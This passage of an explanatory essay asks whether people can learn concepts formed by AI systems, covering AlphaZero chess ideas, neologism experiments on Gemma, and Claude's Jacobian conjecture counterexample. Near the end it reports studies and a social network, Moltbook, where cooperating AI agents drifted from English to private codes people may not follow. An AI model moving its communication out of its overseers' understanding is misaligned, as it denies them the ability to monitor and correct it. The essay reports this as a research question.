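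The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and it shows at most that some of the world's best players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. It can't show what share of those ideas people could learn, because the researchers chose ideas for their teachability. The ideas also concern positions in a game whose rules everyone accepts, so no one had to give up a foundational concept to learn them. But the study supports Kuhn's distinction, because the researchers doubted that their own descriptions captured the concepts, and the grandmasters improved without any description.

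### New words for machine concepts

A grandmaster who has learned an idea this way has no name for it and will find it hard to pass on. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should develop new words for concepts that only one side has. Existing words can mislead people when applied to a machine's concepts. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", to remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one.

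One objection to coining new words is that people can describe any concept in the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but the description could be very long, and repeating it would be impractical, like defining "house" every time you mention one. They also say a new word helps only if the concept is just beyond what the learner already understands, so the word can shorten later conversations, but people still have to be taught the concept.

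Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a language model could explain new words. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training examples paired requests for "a [new word] answer" with answers that all shared one trait, such as being a single sentence long, and did not include a definition of the word.

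The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. A stronger model, Gemini, condensed its replies to a set of questions into a description. To test the description, they put it into Gemma's instructions in place of the new word. The scores give the share of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples that each version closed:

| Habit | New word | Description | First synonym |
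|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven habits | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions did well on average, but the one for "like" failed. Gemma had learned that habit perfectly, and any person could describe it in a few words, yet the description left most of it out. A poor explanation from a machine is therefore weak evidence that the concept is too hard for people.

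Gemma also offered "lack" as a synonym for its one-sentence word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini had not been part of that training, but the same request reduced the median length of its replies from 37 sentences to 4. To these models, "lack" seems to mean something like "brief", a meaning English speakers would not expect.

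In these experiments, people chose the habits and taught them to the model. A harder test would be whether people could learn a concept the model had formed by itself and use the new word for it correctly in unfamiliar cases.

### A counterexample explained in a day

Sometimes a result looks alien only because nobody has found the familiar concepts that explain it. The best example so far is Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge announced on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day, and others confirmed it with Lean.

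The counterexample is a map F made of three polynomials in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but F has no inverse because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Checking this takes minutes but doesn't explain why such a map exists. Terence Tao described the formula as looking like a "massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant of a map like this could have more than 1,300 nonconstant terms, and here they all cancel.

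The explanation starts with multiplication. The cubic x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so it is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

Someone who knows only the cubic cannot tell which pair it came from, so multiplication is not reversible. But if they also know that the linear factor is close to x − 1, only the first pair fits. So multiplication is reversible near each pair if its two factors have no root in common. A counterexample needs a map that is reversible locally but not overall.

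The remaining problem is that a linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, while the conjecture concerns maps between spaces of the same dimension. Mathematicians fixed the scale of the factors and one coefficient of the cubic, which left three dimensions on each side. With the right choice of coefficient, polynomial formulas can turn the curved space of factor pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. In these coordinates, multiplying the factors is essentially Claude's map.

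Tao's post is dated 21 July, and he credits others with already finding a geometric explanation. People therefore went from an unexplained formula to a mostly clear account in about a day, though Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric reason why the last step works. The account explains why the map works, but Claude may have found the map in a different way.

This was fast partly because the explanation needed only concepts that mathematicians already had. A counterexample that depended on a new kind of object would have taken longer, since people would first have had to learn what the object was.

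### Using, checking, explaining and extending

Carter notes that legibility is a matter of degree. It also has several parts: using a result, checking that it is right, explaining why it holds, and extending it to get new results. People may manage one of these without another.

| | Use | Check | Explain | Extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | since the 1950s | trials and experience | in part | related drugs, some unsafe |
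| AlphaZero's chess ideas | in about half of new puzzles | by comparison with AlphaZero's play | roughly | not tested |
| Jacobian counterexample | shows that the conjecture is false | within a day | nearly all of it | generalized, but two dimensions still open in July |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | other proofs can rely on it | certified in Lean | not yet | not yet |

These abilities don't have to come in order. Chemists extended a herbal remedy by altering galegine long before anyone could explain metformin. But extending a result without an explanation is risky. Chemists also made phenformin, a closely related drug that can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid, and people learned which drug was safer only through experience with patients. *Metformin* (2024), a review of metformin's mechanisms, reports that companies sold phenformin widely in the 1960s and that it left the market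 in the late 1970s.

When a machine produces a drug or a theorem, it may be enough for people to be able to use and check it. But they can't question the machine's next step unless they can explain its results, and human scientists can contribute to a field only if they can extend those results.

### Concepts that people may never hold

Some concepts might be too large for human memory. Suppose a machine uses 30 yes-or-no features to decide how to treat patients. If its rule is "treat anyone with more than 15 yeses", a child could learn it. If the treatments follow no pattern across the combinations of answers, the rule is a table with 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, which would take 34 years to read nonstop at one entry a second. Giving the rule a name would not help, because a person would still have to learn the whole table to know what the name meant.

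People can learn large concepts when the parts make sense separately. A chess player sees a castled king behind its pawns as one thing, not four or five pieces. Concepts with hundreds of parts that make sense only together are harder to learn. Nobody knows whether science needs such concepts. Short laws have worked well in physics but may work less well in biology.

AI systems might form other concepts that they can share only with each other. Shalyt and colleagues suggest this could happen in mathematics, in which case human attempts to understand the work might slow the systems down. They cite studies in which cooperating agents drifted from natural language to codes suited to their task. Carter gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where some agents stopped using English. He admits that it is closer to "AI slop" than to science.

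However, a private code can express an ordinary concept. If two agents write "zq" for "moon", a patient observer could work out what it means. "Lack" is a better example of a private concept, because its meaning carried over from Gemma to Gemini and was not obvious to people. But the researchers found that meaning by counting sentences, which worked because the word affected something they already knew how to measure. A concept whose effects showed up only in other unfamiliar concepts would be much harder to learn.

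No one has yet identified a useful machine concept that experts tried hard to learn and could not. That is weak evidence that none exists, since researchers have mostly looked for concepts that people could recognize or be taught.

### What a translation can leave out

Carter, who does not want to slow AI research down, proposes building repositories where people can question AI-generated findings, similar to the preprint servers and protein databases that hold human work on a smaller scale. He also wants AI systems designed to explain findings instead of making them, a translation layer between human and AI science, and tools for tracking how communities of AI scientists change their concepts.

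A translation may omit the most important part of a new concept. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, because it has to use existing words. For example, a translation layer might render a claim from the pace theory for a Newtonian as "gravity makes lower clocks run slower." The Newtonian could use and check that statement, but it still treats gravity as a force, the concept that the pace theory discards.

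Translation is still useful to people who only need to use or check a result. To explain or extend the result, people may have to learn the concept directly, from problems and corrections, as the grandmasters did. Carter's explaining systems could set such problems as well as write summaries.

This kind of teaching takes a lot of effort. Four of the best chess players in the world each studied 12 to 16 positions and made partial progress on 13 ideas, in a game they had played since childhood. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. People cannot be taught everything in them this way, so someone has to decide which new concepts are worth learning, probably with advice from an AI system that understands the concepts better than people do.
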